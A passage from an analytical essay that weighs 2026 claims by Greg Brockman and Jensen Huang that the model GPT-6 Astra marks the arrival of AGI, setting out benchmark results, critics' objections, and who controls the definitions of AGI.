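He expects nothing similar for AGI. Every advance will look inconclusive to someone, and even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how far away it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. People who wait to say that AGI is near until it is respectable to do so may therefore still be waiting when it arrives.

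Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that embarrassment probably explains less than Yudkowsky thinks. The students may have taken the actors' calm as evidence that they were safe, and people in real buildings often ignore alarms and leave only as other signs of fire accumulate. Grace also points out that most dangers, like AI, have no fire alarm, and that people still act on some of them. Other things, such as ordinary conversation about the evidence, may also get a hesitant group to act.

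Events since 2017 support Grace's view that people can come to voice such fears without an alarm. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. ChatGPT's success probably helped, but no single event had made it acceptable to say this. By September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for companies to slow down.

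The reaction to Astra supports Yudkowsky's view that people won't agree on when AGI has arrived. Two of the best-placed executives in the industry said it had, and other informed people promptly disagreed. A fire alarm works partly because people settled what it means and where to go long before it rang. Developers and governments can do the same for a specific danger by publishing a threshold and the response to it beforehand. The people who have to follow the rule can then act even if they never agree about AGI.

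### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

Brockman made his claim to journalists in the week of Astra's release. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He added that people looking back in a couple of years might date AGI's creation to about this time, and perhaps to this model. In an interview he went a little further: "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

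Brockman's claim is hard to disprove because it combines a personal belief with a forecast of what people will later think. Huang states his claim as fact, so the lack of any test matters more.

Roytburg reports that in March Huang described AGI to the podcaster Lex Fridman as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but that he left this definition out of his September post. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told her that Astra could in theory build such a company, but that this remains hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, has done it. By Roytburg's count Huang had declared AGI twice before, and if either declaration was correct, AGI arrived before Astra.

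Brockman gave a reason but no threshold. He stressed that Astra can control a computer, filling in forms and moving through spreadsheets and web pages, often at superhuman speed. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use. An office that checks Astra's work could benefit greatly from a fast system with that score, but the score doesn't show that Astra could replace an employee who works unsupervised.

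On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It stressed that there is no generally accepted test. These are some of the standards and results it considered:

| Test | What the system has to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Converse as a human does | Earlier GPT models only |
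| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't account for through its design | Earlier GPT models only |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games without instructions | Astra: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | Astra: 97.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete multi-step professional work | Astra: 59.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level academic questions, with tools | Astra: 57.2% |

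The first two rows only weakly support a claim about Astra. In Jones and Bergen's longer games, GPT-5 did not match GPT-4.5's earlier score, so a newer model can't be assumed to converse at least as convincingly as its predecessors. In the Lovelace Test, a lack of explanation is poor evidence of originality because developers can't fully explain how a large neural network produces most of its answers.

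The other four rows are direct evidence, and their results are strong but uneven. On AutomationBench, another benchmark that OpenAI reported, Astra scored only 41.4 per cent. The scores can't be ranked against one another because the tasks differ in difficulty and people would not score 100 per cent on all of them. The Society also notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of intelligence. The coffee test, proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee, so on-screen results can't show whether a machine would pass it.

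Within days of the claims, OpenAI proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. The proof still needed independent scrutiny when the Society published its comparison. Even if the proof is correct, its discovery is evidence about the internal model, not about Astra.

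ARC Prize, whose benchmark Brockman had called "saturated", found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. It called the model meaningful progress towards generalisation, but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". According to ARC Prize, the games test exploration, modelling an environment, setting goals, and planning and carrying out actions. Success at all four is impressive, but it doesn't show whether a system can remember a client's preferences for a month or calm an angry customer. ARC Prize's caution deserves extra weight because the foundation would gain attention if people treated a high score on its test as the arrival of AGI.

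### What the critics objected to

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. He expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such failures would refute a claim that Astra has no gaps, but not a claim that it does most cognitive work as well as a typical adult. He also doubts that any single test for general intelligence will ever exist.

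Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the standards themselves. She asks why OpenAI's Charter makes economic value the test of general intelligence, and which humans OpenAI means when it elsewhere describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". She doesn't believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. Her argument supports only the narrower conclusion that nobody can establish whether Astra is AGI.

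Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and called his post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He pointed instead to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consulting firm Forrester, accuses him of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped develop the definition based on a well-educated adult, and some of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

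The accusation is partly fair. The ten tasks date from long before Astra, so Marcus did not invent them to deny its success. But of the two standards he had supported, he chose the much harder one. Scoring Astra on the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues would have better answered a claim about ordinary human-level intelligence.

Marcus's complaint about Huang still stands, because Huang's claim can't be checked as he made it, though it would be easier to assess against a stated standard. Astra would probably meet Chen and colleagues' standard, but the models available in February had already met it, so by that standard Astra wasn't the first to cross the threshold.

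### Who writes the standard, and who may change it

Aguilera Briones proposes asking five questions about any definition of AGI: who wrote it, who has a material interest in the verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, who can check the result or hear an appeal, and who may revise it. The answers aren't scored, and a material interest doesn't make a definition false. But a technically excellent definition can still be a poor public standard if the same party controls every stage.

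| Question | Expert panel, October 2025 | Claims about Astra | OpenAI's Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the standard? | Microsoft and OpenAI, in an unpublished contract | Nobody stated one | OpenAI |
| Who gains from a yes? | OpenAI, whose payments would end | OpenAI and Nvidia, through sales and investment | The public, if the controls work |
| Who certifies? | The panel, after OpenAI's declaration | The executives themselves | OpenAI |
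| Who checks? | The panel, with no published appeal | Outsiders, who have to supply their own test | Outside testers, but OpenAI makes the finding |
| Who may revise it? | The two companies together | The executives, at any time | OpenAI |

The second row helps in judging how far to trust each verdict. A finding that Astra was Critical forced OpenAI to tighten controls and limit access, so the company had a reason not to reach it. The finding also advertised how powerful the model was, but OpenAI could have boasted about that without accepting restrictions. Brockman and Huang faced no such restrictions for saying that AGI had arrived. OpenAI sells the model, and Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI used to train it. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly did, though this can't show whether the claim is true.

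The same questions apply to critics. Marcus has a reputation as a sceptic to protect, and he has bet on his position. The AGI Society has an interest in keeping the question within the research community it represents. Their claims are easier to check than Huang's because they named standards that other people can apply.

Aguilera Briones warns that a ministry or a favoured national company can capture a definition just as a foreign laboratory can, so moving the decision to a government would not automatically make it fairer. A country may sensibly adopt a standard written elsewhere, provided it can examine the standard, contest changes to it, certify results itself and stop using it if it no longer serves the public. Aguilera Briones calls this capacity "definitional sovereignty", and says it also requires the country's own definition to be open to public challenge and to review by the courts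 or another authority.

The power to revise a standard matters most when the system's developer holds it. Altman has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", and OpenAI's stated goal is now an automated AI researcher. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, Altman and Jakub Pachocki said they would "define what that means" when they get there. The more specific goal is an improvement, but if OpenAI defines it after seeing what its system can do, outsiders will again need their own test for a milestone the company has already announced.
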